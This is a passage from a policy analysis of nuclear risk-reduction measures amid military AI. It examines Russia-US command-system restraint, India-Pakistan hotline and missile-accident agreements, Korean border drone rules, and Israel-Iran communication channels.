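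The war makes such rules harder to agree on in some places than in others. Russia may see an American surveillance drone over the Black Sea as part of Ukraine's war effort, and would not want to promise it safe passage. A US-Russian or NATO-Russian agreement also would not bind Ukraine. The Arctic and the North Atlantic would be easier places to start, and the Baltic might come next if tension over Russian shipping and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad does not get worse.

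### Leave warning and command systems alone

A promise not to interfere with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would demand more of both sides, because they would have to give up possible targets. A modest first step would be to build on the 1971 accidents agreement, which already requires each side to report signs of interference with its warning systems if they could create a risk of nuclear war. Washington and Moscow could, without a new treaty, confirm that this includes interference by AI agents and extend the requirement to false alarms that AI produces.

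They could then exchange a short list of systems that neither would attack, by cyber means or otherwise. Large warning radars are the obvious candidates because their locations are public and they are hard to confuse with other targets. Satellites and communications networks that also support conventional forces would be much harder to agree on. Russia would want some American systems off the list if it believed they were helping Ukraine, and the Pentagon would have similar doubts about Russian systems.

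Each government would also have to apply the promise to its software. For example, it could block its automated cyber tools from entering any network on the list, even to pursue an intruder. The European Leadership Network recommends several layers of barriers to keep AI tools from reaching data or functions beyond their authorised role. A rival could not inspect those barriers, so it would have to judge whether the promise was being kept mainly by whether attacks occurred.

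After Ukraine attacked Russian early-warning radars in 2024, American officials reportedly told Kyiv they were concerned. The United States and its allies could go further by refusing to provide intelligence or weapons for attacks on radars used mainly for nuclear warning. Ukraine could reasonably object to protecting the installations of a country that is bombing its cities, especially if a radar also helped Russia's air defences, so a formal pledge is unlikely before a ceasefire. Western governments could still reduce the risk now by quietly withholding such help.

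### A new treaty that mentions AI

A successor to New START would be the most valuable of these steps but also the most difficult. Trump wants a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", preferably with China, which refuses to join negotiations at this stage. In January 2026 he said he would also make a deal with Russia alone. A source told Kommersant that by August Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. In November, according to RIA Novosti, the US ambassador to NATO said a new treaty with all nuclear powers was possible. Such a treaty would be even harder to reach.

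The two sides also disagree about what a successor to New START should cover. The United States wants to limit Russia's battlefield nuclear weapons, while Russia wants limits on American missile defence and is concerned about long-range conventional weapons. Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, has warned that American plans for weapons in orbit could endanger talks on a successor, according to Izvestia. Even New START, which built on an earlier treaty, took about a year to negotiate. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov expects a replacement to take a long time, as DeCamp reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). The US Senate would then have to approve any new treaty by a two-thirds majority.

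AI would probably be among the easier subjects to negotiate. The treaty could repeat that people control decisions on nuclear use, count Poseidon however autonomous it is, and let either side raise concerns about AI at regular meetings of a joint commission like New START's. Officials could also discuss a puzzling alarm there without waiting for a summit. A ban on all AI in nuclear command would fail, however, because the American armed forces plan to use it widely.

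Perry World House identifies the war and American concern about China's growing arsenal as among the main obstacles to extending New START, so a ceasefire would remove only part of the problem. But governments could agree on the sentence on human control before resolving these issues. Russia and the United States each made such a commitment in their reports to the 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and their officials could use the dialogue promised in Shenzhen to agree on common wording. France and Britain could then add their names without including their own weapons in the talks.

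## What would work between India and Pakistan, and with China?

The measures most likely to work between India and Pakistan are small additions to agreements both governments still keep. The most promising is a requirement to report stray missiles and drones immediately over their military hotline. Limits on Indian weapons are much less likely to work, because India also arms against China. India and China have rules for their disputed border but no nuclear agreement.

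### Minutes from the border

The Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* points out that India and Pakistan, unlike Russia and the United States, are neighbours with a direct territorial dispute. Both claim Kashmir, and India blames Pakistan for terrorist attacks there. A missile can cross the border within three minutes of launch and land a few minutes later, before the two leaders could arrange a phone call.

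India has much larger conventional forces than Pakistan, so Pakistan keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first and tries to convince India that a major conventional attack could lead it to do so. India has a no-first-use policy, but in 2003 it reserved the right to answer chemical or biological attacks with nuclear weapons, according to the BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?*. Indian software that finds Pakistan's mobile launchers would threaten the nuclear weapons Pakistan relies on to make up for its smaller conventional forces.

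Cruise missiles add to the uncertainty because a radar crew cannot tell what kind of warhead an incoming missile carries. Pakistan has cruise missiles that can carry nuclear warheads. Indian analysts insist that India's are conventional, but Pakistan doubts this.

### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May India struck nine sites it described as terrorist camps. In the four days of fighting that followed, about 70 people died, and each side fired missiles deep into the other's territory for the first time since both acquired nuclear weapons, according to Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025).

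*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials. During the crisis, both armed forces used swarms of drones to probe and overwhelm air defences, along with loitering munitions, which circle until they have a target. An operator can steer these munitions by video link or let them pick their own targets, but neither government has published enough to show how often each happened. Indian officers have credited AI tools with helping to analyse intelligence, but outsiders cannot check how much the tools contributed.

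AI's role in propaganda is clearer. Fabricated videos and audio clips depicted Indian officials apologising to Pakistan and Pakistani leaders conceding defeat. India's chief of defence staff said the armed forces had spent 15 per cent of their time countering false news, according to a report that Wan cites.

The most dangerous moment probably came at about 2.30 a.m. Indian time on 10 May, when India struck the Nur Khan airbase. The base is close to Pakistan's National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that the strike was not aimed at nuclear facilities, but Pakistan could have seen it as a sign that India could destroy its nuclear command. Pakistan's defence minister denied reports from later that morning that the prime minister had called a meeting of the authority.

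American diplomats pressed both governments to stop fighting, and the two armies then settled the ceasefire over the hotline between their directors general of military operations. India had reportedly told the Americans that any offer had to come through this line. The Pakistani director called at 9.15 a.m. Indian time and got no answer, reportedly because his Indian counterpart was in a meeting. They first spoke at 1.15 p.m., agreed on a ceasefire at 3.30 p.m. and put it into effect at 5 p.m.

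The hotline was therefore essential, but getting an answer took four hours. To handle an accident involving a missile or drone, it would need duty officers who could take a call and pass on a warning without waiting for the director.

### Which agreements still function?

| Agreement | What it requires | Recent record | Gap for military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attack agreement, 1988 | No action to destroy or damage the other's nuclear facilities; an exchange of lists every 1 January | Working; latest exchange in January 2026 | Unclear on cyberattacks; did not protect Nur Khan |
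| Exercises agreement, 1991 | Notice of large exercises and troop movements; warships keep three nautical miles apart | Current practice unclear | Written for crewed forces |
| Airspace agreement, 1991 | Combat aircraft generally stay 10 km from the other's airspace | Could not restrain either side in May 2025 | Does not mention drones |
| Foreign secretaries' hotline, 2004 | Urgent contact between senior diplomats | No known use in a crisis | No known procedure for AI accidents |
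| Missile test agreement, 2005 | At least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests | Mostly observed, with gaps | Omits cruise missiles and drones |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 2007 | Immediate notice of serious accidents with nuclear weapons | Never tested; may have lapsed | Omits conventional weapons |
| Military operations hotline | Direct contact between the two armies | Carried the ceasefire talks in May 2025 | No known procedure for AI accidents |

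The oldest nuclear agreement between India and Pakistan, which bars attacks on each other's nuclear installations, is in the best condition. The Tribune's *India, Pak uphold pact on not hitting each other's nuclear installations* reports that it held during the fighting, and News On AIR reports that the exchange of lists of installations in January 2026 was the 35th in a row. In April 2025 Pakistan claimed the right to suspend all its agreements with India. South Asian Voices (2025) found it unclear whether this included the nuclear ones, a question that the pact's survival partly answers. Pakistan still issued a public warning to aircraft for a missile test in the same week as its claim.

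*Military Confidence Building Measures between India and Pakistan* (2025), from the Indian military think tank CLAWS, calls the nuclear measures the most successful of the two countries' confidence-building measures. One reason is that they require very little. The 1988 agreement, reprinted in *Deadly Impasse*, requires each side to report any change to its nuclear facilities, but the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) notes that the lists they exchange leave out newly built facilities. India gave no notice of a submarine-launched missile test in 2016, and neither side appears to announce all its tests of short-range ballistic missiles.

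The airspace agreement has a different weakness. It provides no way to settle disputed facts. In August 1999, Indian fighters shot down a Pakistani naval patrol aircraft. India said the plane had flown 10 kilometres into Indian airspace, while Pakistan said it had never left Pakistani airspace (Reuters, *India says Pakistan violated airspace accord*). The two governments would find it even harder to agree on where a small drone had been.

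India and Pakistan could update their 1988 agreement without making a new commitment. It forbids "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear facility, which could include a cyberattack. The two countries could confirm that reading and add that it also applies to AI agents.

### The missile India did not mean to fire

At about 7 p.m. on 9 March 2022, an Indian air force unit accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile. According to Pakistani briefings cited in South Asian Voices' *SAV Q&A with Frank O'Donnell* (2022), the missile reached the border in about three minutes and crashed near the town of Mian Channu four minutes later. It carried no warhead and killed nobody.

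India is not known to have used any of its hotlines to warn Pakistan. The Pakistani armed forces announced the intrusion on 10 March, and India acknowledged it the next day. It blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance, as DW reported in *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). Pakistan demanded a joint investigation, arguing in a foreign ministry statement (2022) that an internal Indian inquiry was not enough because the missile had landed in Pakistan. India held its own inquiry anyway. In August it found that three officers had not followed standard procedures and dismissed them, according to Kadidal (2022).

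No existing agreement clearly required a warning:

- **The 2005 agreement** covers only planned tests of ballistic missiles. In 2005 India had declined a Pakistani proposal to include cruise missiles, according to CASS, a Pakistani think tank.
- **The 2007 agreement** covers only accidents with nuclear weapons, and India says the BrahMos is conventional. It may also have expired. The last extension that Pakistan's foreign ministry announced (2017) was for five years from 2017, so unless the two governments renewed the agreement quietly, it had lapsed about two weeks before the accident. The Stimson Center still counted it among the current measures in 2024.
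- **The 1991 airspace agreement** comes closest. Its text requires a prompt investigation of accidental violations and a report to the other air force "without delay". But it deals with aircraft, and it asks for the results of an inquiry, not for a warning while something is still in the air.

Pakistan stayed calm partly because the evidence suggested an accident. O'Donnell, an American specialist, says that there was only one missile, no Indian forces were moving, and Pakistani surveillance may have shown that it was unarmed. Shukla (2022), in *BrahMos can't be mistaken for nuclear-tipped missile*, adds that Pakistan's air defences would almost certainly have recognised the type. However, O'Donnell notes that Pakistan suspects some BrahMos missiles have a nuclear role, and media reports suggested that it had considered a retaliatory strike. The accident also happened at a quiet time, whereas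 in May 2025 the same missile would have looked like another attack.

The most reassuring of these clues was that the officers' mistake released only one missile. An accident with autonomous weapons might lack that clue, because a software fault shared by a group of drones could send 20 of them across the border together.

### What an amended agreement would have required

| Moment | What India did | What an amended agreement would require |
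|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | Gave no notice, since by its account it had planned no test | Nothing for maintenance; three days' notice of any cruise missile test |
| While the missile was flying | Made no known call | A hotline message giving its course, saying that it was unarmed and unintended, and accepting that Pakistan might shoot it down |
| Within an hour | Made no known call | Written confirmation, and a halt to work on similar missiles |
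| Within two days | Admitted the launch and blamed a malfunction | Flight data, with no statement of cause until investigators had established one |
| Within months | Dismissed three officers | The findings, and the steps taken to prevent a repeat |

The first row shows the limits of the most common proposal, which is to extend the 2005 agreement to cruise missiles. Analysts called for this after the accident, and the Stimson Center argues that advance notice would have left Pakistan better prepared. But if the launch happened during maintenance, as India says, there was no test to announce. A notification rule alone might even have made things worse, because without an announced test, Pakistani officers could have ruled out one innocent explanation. O'Donnell's other proposal, immediate notice of an accidental launch, is the more important addition.

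Seven minutes leaves little time for a warning call. If the Indian crew had needed one minute to understand what had happened and two more to reach a Pakistani duty officer, the missile would already have been at the border, though the call could still have arrived before anyone in Pakistan decided how to respond. O'Donnell also argues that India had ample time to order the missile to self-destruct. That would be true of a test, with staff watching the flight, but a maintenance crew may have had nobody ready to give the order.

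India's defence ministry blamed the missile launch on a technical malfunction within two days, but five months later its air force blamed three people. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani institute, used details from a later Indian court filing to argue that the launch was either careless or deliberate. The cause of an autonomous weapon's failure could take even longer to find, so the first message about such a failure should report only what the weapon is doing.

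The same agreement could extend the measures already suggested for uncrewed craft at sea to drones and autonomous weapons. Each government would give notice of tests near the border, require craft that lose contact to turn away or land, and ground similar craft after an accident. The BrahMos case also suggests requiring that no weapon can launch during training and maintenance until a person has released it individually. A rival could not verify compliance with this rule, but each government has its own reasons to follow it.

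India and Pakistan already have a legal route to such changes. The 2005 agreement, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, provides for yearly consultations on possible amendments and keeps test notices confidential. Finding the political will is harder. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) gives two reasons why the accident led to no such changes. It caused no crisis, so India could treat it as a disciplinary matter. India also regards the 2005 agreement as one about nuclear missiles, so adding the BrahMos would undermine its claim that the missile is conventional.

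Putting the new rules into the 1991 airspace agreement would avoid the second problem. That agreement covers conventional aircraft and already requires the two air forces to use the telephone line between the army headquarters in an emergency. India could promise to report a stray BrahMos missile without implying anything about its warhead.

The first problem may have eased, since the fighting of May 2025 did far more harm than the 2022 accident. The 1991 agreements also followed a series of crises, over large exercises. But the structured nuclear dialogue has been dormant for more than a decade, and sources cited by EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, still described relations as frozen in late 2025.

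### Human control and drones near the border

Indian and Pakistani experts have made several proposals, some of them jointly. Ahmed and Mishra, in *Cooperative Measures to Support the Indo-Pak Agreement on Reducing Risk from Accidents*, looked for ways to strengthen the 2007 agreement. Akhtar and Neog (2024), in *Through the Sands of Time*, argue that other countries have paid too little attention to the 1988 agreement. On AI, the Indian specialist Sethi wants all nuclear-armed states to commit to human responsibility for nuclear decisions and ban autonomous weapons that deliver nuclear warheads.

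**A joint statement on human control** could start from what each government has said separately. India told the Conference on Disarmament in 2026 that humans would take the decision to use nuclear weapons, while Pakistan has endorsed the principle without quite promising to follow it. Going further would be harder. Saalman found Indian task forces and envoys on AI reluctant to discuss its nuclear uses, let alone make commitments. A statement limited to the final decision would change little. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an Indian commentary, reports few signs that India will automate its nuclear command soon, given how firmly politicians control the weapons.

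It would be more useful for both countries to promise not to use nuclear weapons solely because of an AI-generated warning. India could accept this fairly easily, since its doctrine is to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation. Pakistan might hesitate after the strike on Nur Khan air base, because a state that fears losing its leadership in a first strike has more reason to act on a warning. It could still agree to require confirmation from a second source that does not depend on the same software.

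India may not want to sign anything with Pakistan. In 2012, when Pakistan proposed bilateral arrangements for sharing information on nuclear safety, India replied that international ones were sufficient. The two governments could instead make identical statements separately, for instance in Geneva, and neither would have to present its statement as a concession to the other.

**Rules for drones near the border** would do more to prevent an incident. The 1991 airspace agreement counts reconnaissance aircraft as combat aircraft, so a strict reading would keep every surveillance drone at least 10 kilometres away. India would reject that, because it uses drones against infiltration and drug smuggling. But the agreement also lets unarmed transport aircraft fly as close as 1,000 metres to the other side's airspace, so the same limit could apply to unarmed drones, with armed drones kept to the 10-kilometre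 rule.

A drone that strays at 100 kilometres an hour takes six minutes to reach the border from 10 kilometres away, which may be enough time for its owner to call the other side. From 1,000 metres it takes 36 seconds, so the owner would usually have to explain afterwards. Neither government controls the smugglers' drones, and militants could use armed ones to provoke a clash. Military drones would therefore need a radio signal that border forces on both sides recognise, and a drone without that signal should not count as proof of an attack by the other state.

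Both rules work only if each side can reach someone on the other. The Stimson Center proposes nuclear risk reduction centres like the American and Russian ones, encrypted hotlines, joint crisis exercises and regular reviews of the agreements. The centres would help most, because their staff would be on duty even when senior officers were unavailable.

### Why India will not leave China out

Limiting India and Pakistan to 170 warheads each, Pakistan's estimated total, would hold India to little more than a quarter of China's current stockpile, which is growing. Pakistan might still see the limit as fair. Limits on missiles would raise the same problem. In March 2024 India tested an Agni-V that can carry several warheads, four months after Pakistan tested a missile of that kind. The Agni-V's long range matters mainly against China, but Pakistan cannot ignore the missile.

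Limits on AI would be at least as hard to confine to one rival. If India promised Pakistan not to develop software for tracking mobile launchers, it could not use such software to track Chinese launchers either. ORF argues that India has to keep pace with both neighbours, citing the deadly clash with Chinese troops in 2020 and the fighting with Pakistan in 2025.

India also suspects China and Pakistan of working together. In July 2025 its deputy army chief, Lieutenant General Rahul Singh, said China had given Pakistan live information on Indian deployments during the conflict. Pakistan denied receiving outside help. If Indian officers believe Chinese satellites feed Pakistani targeting software, they will see little value in an agreement that binds Pakistan but not China.

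This objection is much weaker against rules about conduct at a particular border than against limits on what India may own or develop. Keeping armed drones at least 10 kilometres from Pakistan, or reporting a stray missile, would not weaken India's forces facing China.

### What India and China already have

India and China agreed in 1993 and 1996 on rules for the Line of Actual Control, their disputed border. Under the 1996 agreement, they must avoid exercises of more than one division (about 15,000 troops) close to the line and announce exercises of more than one brigade (about 5,000). Combat aircraft must stay at least 10 kilometres away unless the other side has been notified. The two governments also agreed to reduce their forces near the line but never settled where the reductions would apply.

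The agreements kept guns out of a deadly border clash in 2020 but did not prevent it. Indian and Chinese troops fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan valley that June, and 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers were killed. India's foreign minister later explained that the agreements barred the use of firearms. After the clash, both countries moved tens of thousands of extra troops to the border, and they did not agree on new patrol arrangements until October 2024.

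A smaller incident offers a better model for AI. In December 2017, an Indian drone lost contact with its operators and crashed on the Chinese side of the border. By India's account, its border troops alerted their Chinese counterparts at once, and the Chinese replied with the drone's location. China protested about the intrusion, but the incident did not escalate. The alert was a routine step, and it was the kind of warning that India failed to give Pakistan in 2022.

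India could propose the same drone rule to Pakistan and China, since its agreements with each already use a distance of 10 kilometres. With two parallel texts, China and Pakistan would not have to negotiate together, and India would not have to accept a restriction on one border that did not apply on the other.

Nuclear measures between India and China are harder, because China does not recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state and has avoided any talks that might imply that it does. Both countries have a no-first-use policy, but they have never made a mutual pledge of it. Advance notice of missile launches might be more acceptable. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) calls such notice one of the most important current tools for reducing risk. China already exchanges it with Russia, and India with Pakistan. India and China could present an agreement as a flight-safety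 measure, without mentioning India's nuclear status, if it covered both ballistic missiles and space rockets and required notice only of dates and areas.

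## What can be done in Korea and the Middle East?

North Korea and Israel have few agreed channels with their adversaries, so the most promising measures in both regions are those a government can take without signing an agreement. In Korea, an American-led command has a telephone line to North Korea's army. In the Middle East, other governments can carry messages between Israel and Iran, but no measure that requires Israel to admit it has nuclear weapons will work.

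### North Korea's automatic strike

In September 2022 North Korea passed a law giving its leader, Kim Jong Un, sole authority over its nuclear weapons. Under the law, if a hostile attack endangers his command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. The Arms Control Association, in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, interprets the clause as a way to deter a "decapitation" strike, an attack meant to kill the leadership. American and South Korean forces have rehearsed such attacks.

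The word "automatically" in North Korea's law could describe people or machines. Officers might have standing orders to fire if they lose contact with Pyongyang, or the country might have an automated system like Russia's Perimetr. In either case, a cyberattack or even a power failure that cut off contact with Pyongyang could look like the attack the law describes. Ellen Kim warns in *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary from the US think tank CSIS, that automating command at lower levels could make a crisis less stable.

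The law also lets North Korea fire first if it detects an imminent attack on its leadership or nuclear command. The country revised its constitution in March 2026 and published the text in November. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) reports that the revision added rules for nuclear command. Han estimates that North Korea has 60 to 100 weapons, compared with SIPRI's estimate of 60, and produces enough material for 7 to 18 more each year.

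### Two plans to strike first

South Korea has no nuclear weapons and relies on American ones for protection. Its strategy has three parts: a pre-emptive strike called Kill Chain, missile defence, and massive retaliation against the North's leadership. Kill Chain would hit the North's nuclear weapons and command posts if an attack seemed imminent, and the North Korean law appears to refer to it (Reuters, *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*, in Lincoln Daily News). Each side therefore plans to strike first if it thinks the other is about to attack.

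Both Koreas are also adding AI and drones. South Korea finished launching five military reconnaissance satellites in 2025. Together they can revisit a site about every two hours, and software can search their images for missile launchers. In October 2026 President Lee Jae Myung promised wider use of AI and of teams of crewed and uncrewed systems, according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows to seek measures to reduce military tensions with N. Korea* (2026). Later that month North Korean leader Kim Jong Un called for "absolute superiority" in drones at an exhibition of attack and multipurpose models. He also wants more military AI, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026). Neither government has published enough to show what its software does in choosing targets.

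Better surveillance could push Kim to fire earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that he thinks a surprise attack that disarmed him would be three times as bad as a nuclear war in which he managed to fire. If d is the chance that such an attack would succeed, firing first looks better to him than waiting once the chance of an attack exceeds 1 / (1 + 2d). He would have to be 83 per cent sure of an attack if d were 10 per cent, but only 36 per cent sure if AI-assisted tracking raised d to 90 per cent.

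American threats to destroy Kim's government if he uses nuclear weapons have the opposite effect. If he thought a surprise attack would be only 1.2 times as bad as a nuclear war, he would have to be 85 per cent sure even with d at 90 per cent. The allies therefore have reason to keep the threat of retaliation credible and to do less to suggest that they could kill him before he fires.

A second danger is that the two plans could trigger each other. Kim might move launchers out of their shelters because he fears an attack, and South Korean software might classify this as preparation for a launch. But the same satellites could show that most launchers had not moved, which would give Seoul a reason to wait.

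### The 2018 agreement

The two Koreas came closest to managing these risks in September 2018, when Kim met President Moon Jae-in in Pyongyang and their defence ministers signed a military agreement. It banned artillery drills and large field exercises within 5 kilometres of the Military Demarcation Line, the land border set by the 1953 armistice. It also created buffer zones at sea and required each side to withdraw 11 guard posts and give repeated warnings before firing. Drones had to stay 10 kilometres from the line in the west and 15 in the east. The airspace agreement between India and Pakistan still has no such rule.

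In December 2022 five North Korean drones flew into the South, and one reached northern Seoul. South Korean forces failed to shoot any down and sent their own drones north. The United Nations Command, the American-led force that oversees the armistice in the South, found that both sides had violated it. After North Korea launched a spy satellite in November 2023, South Korea suspended the flight restrictions so that its surveillance aircraft could return to the border. The North then abandoned the whole agreement. The South suspended the rest in June 2024, after North Korean balloons dropped rubbish on its territory.

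South Korea gave up the flight restrictions first because they limited its view of North Korean artillery, and any new restrictions would face the same objection. Drones can also be hard to attribute. When North Korea complained in October 2024 that drones had dropped leaflets on Pyongyang, Seoul would not confirm whether it had sent them. Prosecutors later charged former president Yoon Suk Yeol with ordering the flights to provoke the North.

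### Where things stand in late 2026

The two Koreas had restored neither the agreement nor their hotlines by early November 2026. North Korea stopped answering the military line in April 2023, and in June 2026 Lee said that all channels were cut. He has been inconsistent about the agreement. His speech on 15 August did not mention restoring it and instead proposed ending the war, as the South Korean outlet Edaily reported in *李대통령 경축사, 919 군사합의 복원 빠지고…"전쟁 끝내자" 제안* (2026). But a month later he called the agreement his guide.

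On 21 September a mine explosion in the Demilitarized Zone on the border injured three South Korean soldiers. South Korea and the UN Command blamed newly laid North Korean mines, but North Korea denied responsibility. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that on 2 October Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, dismissed Lee's call for dialogue as clowning and repeated that the North meant to close all channels.

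On 23 October, Seoul formally proposed military talks to restore the hotlines and agree on where the border runs. North Korea had ignored a similar offer in November 2025, according to ABC News' *South Korea proposes military talks with North Korea* (2026), and it is not known to have accepted this one. The Korea Times' *UN chief calls for restoration of inter-Korean communication channels amid DMZ tensions* (2026) reports that in early November UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging both sides to reopen military communications.

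Autonomous patrols would make the border dispute more dangerous. South Korea counted 50 North Korean crossings by late October, while a North Korean marshal insisted that his army knew exactly where the line was. Some of the border markers have disappeared. If each army programmed its drones with its own map, drones from both sides could follow their instructions and still meet in territory that each army considered its own.

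### What the allies could do without Kim's agreement

The most practical channel is the UN Command's telephone at Panmunjom, the border village used for talks. In October 2024, long after the North had stopped answering Seoul, North Korea's army tried to prevent an accidental clash by using this line to tell the Americans that it was about to fortify the border. The UN Command could use the same line to report a stray South Korean drone or a malfunctioning weapon. The United States would need to authorize duty officers to send such messages within minutes, and South Korea would need to let an American officer tell Pyongyang about South Korean mistakes.

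South Korea could also restore the 2018 limits on drones unilaterally. Its new satellites would make up for some of the lost surveillance, though they cannot monitor artillery continuously. The United States would have to keep its own drones behind the same line and share enough imagery to fill the gaps. South Korea could announce in advance that it would end the restriction if North Korea moved more artillery towards the border.

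Restraint in targeting North Korea's command systems would do the most to reduce Kim's fear of a surprise attack, but would also be the most controversial option. The United States and South Korea could promise never to launch a Kill Chain strike solely on an AI-generated warning, and bar automated cyber tools from North Korea's nuclear command network. They could also stop publicising exercises that simulate killing Kim.

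South Korea cannot make such promises alone, because an American general would command the allied forces in wartime. Lee wants his country to regain that role as soon as possible (Ji, 2026, *Lee calls for swift ‘restoration,’ not ‘transfer,’ of wartime command from US*). Han calls for "integrated nuclear sharing" between the allies rather than restraint. Many South Koreans would agree that restraint towards a state that rehearses nuclear strikes on their ports and airbases looks like weakness. The first promise should be the easiest to defend, since it requires giving up no weapons and still allows a strike on confirmed evidence.

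Direct talks between the United States and North Korea would offer more, but Pyongyang sees little need for them. In November Kim Yo Jong said there was no reason to talk unless Washington gave up its hostile policy, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea says dialogue with US option but not must* (2026). As signs of hostility, she cited a joint US, South Korean and Japanese commitment to the North's denuclearisation and the American accusation that North Korea had robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Washington could offer talks only about accidents, leaving denuclearisation off the agenda, but Japan in particular might fear that this meant accepting the North's arsenal as permanent.

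China and Russia could encourage Kim to keep the Panmunjom line open, and Sweden, which represents American interests in Pyongyang, could carry messages that are less urgent. Expecting much more would be unwise. Han argues that Beijing sees the North's arsenal as a useful counterweight to American influence, and that the treaty with Moscow has emboldened Pyongyang.

### An arsenal that Israel does not acknowledge

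Israel has said since the 1960s that it will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East, without explaining what "introduce" means. In 1969 President Richard Nixon reportedly agreed with Prime Minister Golda Meir to stop pressing Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as long as it did not test or declare a weapon. This policy, known as opacity, lets Israel deter its enemies while giving its neighbours less political reason to build their own weapons. It also helps Washington avoid questions about why the United States tolerates the arsenal. When an Israeli minister said in November 2023 that a nuclear strike on Gaza was "one of the possibilities", Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu suspended him from cabinet meetings.

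Israel's policy of nuclear opacity rules out many of the usual confidence-building measures. Israel could not describe its nuclear doctrine or list its nuclear bases without admitting that it has nuclear weapons. The policy also creates a risk of inadvertent escalation. If Iran used AI to find Israeli command bunkers, its officers could not know whether one of them also controlled nuclear forces, and Israel could not warn them without abandoning opacity.

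The Middle East's most serious attempt at arms control failed over Israel's nuclear weapons. After the 1991 Madrid peace conference, the United States and Russia chaired talks on arms control and regional security among Israel, Egypt, Jordan and other Arab participants. Iran was never invited. The delegates made the most progress on measures that weren't specific to nuclear weapons. They drafted rules for preventing incidents at sea and set up a communications network that initially ran through The Hague. The talks stalled in 1995 because Egypt wanted Israel's nuclear weapons on the agenda, while Israel wanted to address peace and conventional security first, and the work on these other measures was lost as well.

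### The wars with Iran

Israel's main adversary, Iran, has no nuclear weapons, so the dangers differ from those between two nuclear-armed states. Israel might consider nuclear use if it feared a catastrophic defeat, and Iran might decide that it needs a bomb. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and killed several top Iranian commanders in the first hours, and the United States joined the attack nine days later. Both countries fought Iran again in 2026, and a strained ceasefire was in place by June.

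According to Perry World House, these efforts had not destroyed Iran's nuclear programme or forced Tehran to negotiate it away by November 2026. They may have strengthened the case for a weapon. INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* reports that in October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Iran's supreme leader, said he would support building a bomb if he could return to the 1990s. Kim can also see from these attacks what happens to commanders without nuclear weapons.

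The best-known evidence on Israel's military AI comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a target before approving a strike. The military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems only helped analysts. If the report is accurate, officers formally made each decision but had little time to question the program's output. No public evidence establishes that AI has a role in Israel's nuclear forces. A more immediate worry is that AI used for intelligence analysis could wrongly indicate that Iran is assembling a bomb and set off another war.

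### Measures that need no admission

Some measures can avoid the nuclear question by covering all weapons of a certain kind, or none in particular.

| Measure | How it avoids the question | What it would ask of the United States | What it would ask of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident line | Covers any missile, aircraft or drone | Connect Israel, and report its own accidents | Oman, Qatar or Switzerland would staff a relay day and night |
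| Third-party messages | Deal only with what has happened and what comes next | Pass Iranian messages to Israel quickly and unaltered | The same states would carry messages even while under attack |
| Launch notices | Cover all ballistic missile tests and space launches | Compare the notices with its satellite data | Neighbours would relay the notices to their own air defences |
| Statement on human control | Refers to "all weapons systems" | Accept wording that never mentions nuclear weapons | Arab states would not treat the statement as an admission |
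| Sparing command systems | Protects national leadership and warning networks in general | Apply the same limit to its own attacks | Russia and China would not help either side find these targets |

An incident line cannot prevent accidents if warnings come too late. In 2015 Israel and Russia set one up to avoid clashes between their forces in Syria. In September 2018, during an Israeli air raid, Syrian air defences shot down a Russian aircraft by mistake, killing all 15 people on board. Russia said Israel had given it less than a minute's warning, which Israel disputed. Israel and Iran would find it much harder to set up a line, since neither wants official contact with the other.

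Third parties already carry some messages between adversaries. Switzerland has represented American interests in Iran since 1980, and in January 2020, after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, both governments reportedly used the Swiss to signal that they wanted to avoid a wider war. Iran then fired missiles at American troops in Iraq. A few hours later, an Iranian air-defence crew expecting retaliation mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing 176 people. Messages between governments can help leaders stop a conflict from escalating, but they do not necessarily reach the crews operating air defences.

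Speed is the main limit on messages passed through intermediaries. An Iranian ballistic missile takes about 12 minutes to reach Israel, so a message that went through a Swiss diplomat and then an American official would probably arrive after the missile. Such channels suit warnings before a launch and explanations afterwards. In June 2025 Iran gave advance notice of its missile attack on an American base in Qatar, and President Donald Trump publicly thanked Iran for it. These channels could also carry a warning about a drone that had lost contact with its operators, since a slow drone might take several hours to fly from Iran to Israel.

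China's wording that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control is vague enough that Israel could adopt a similar sentence without confirming that any of its systems is nuclear. But the promise would not reassure anyone about a particular weapon, and Israel would be unlikely to explain which systems it covered.

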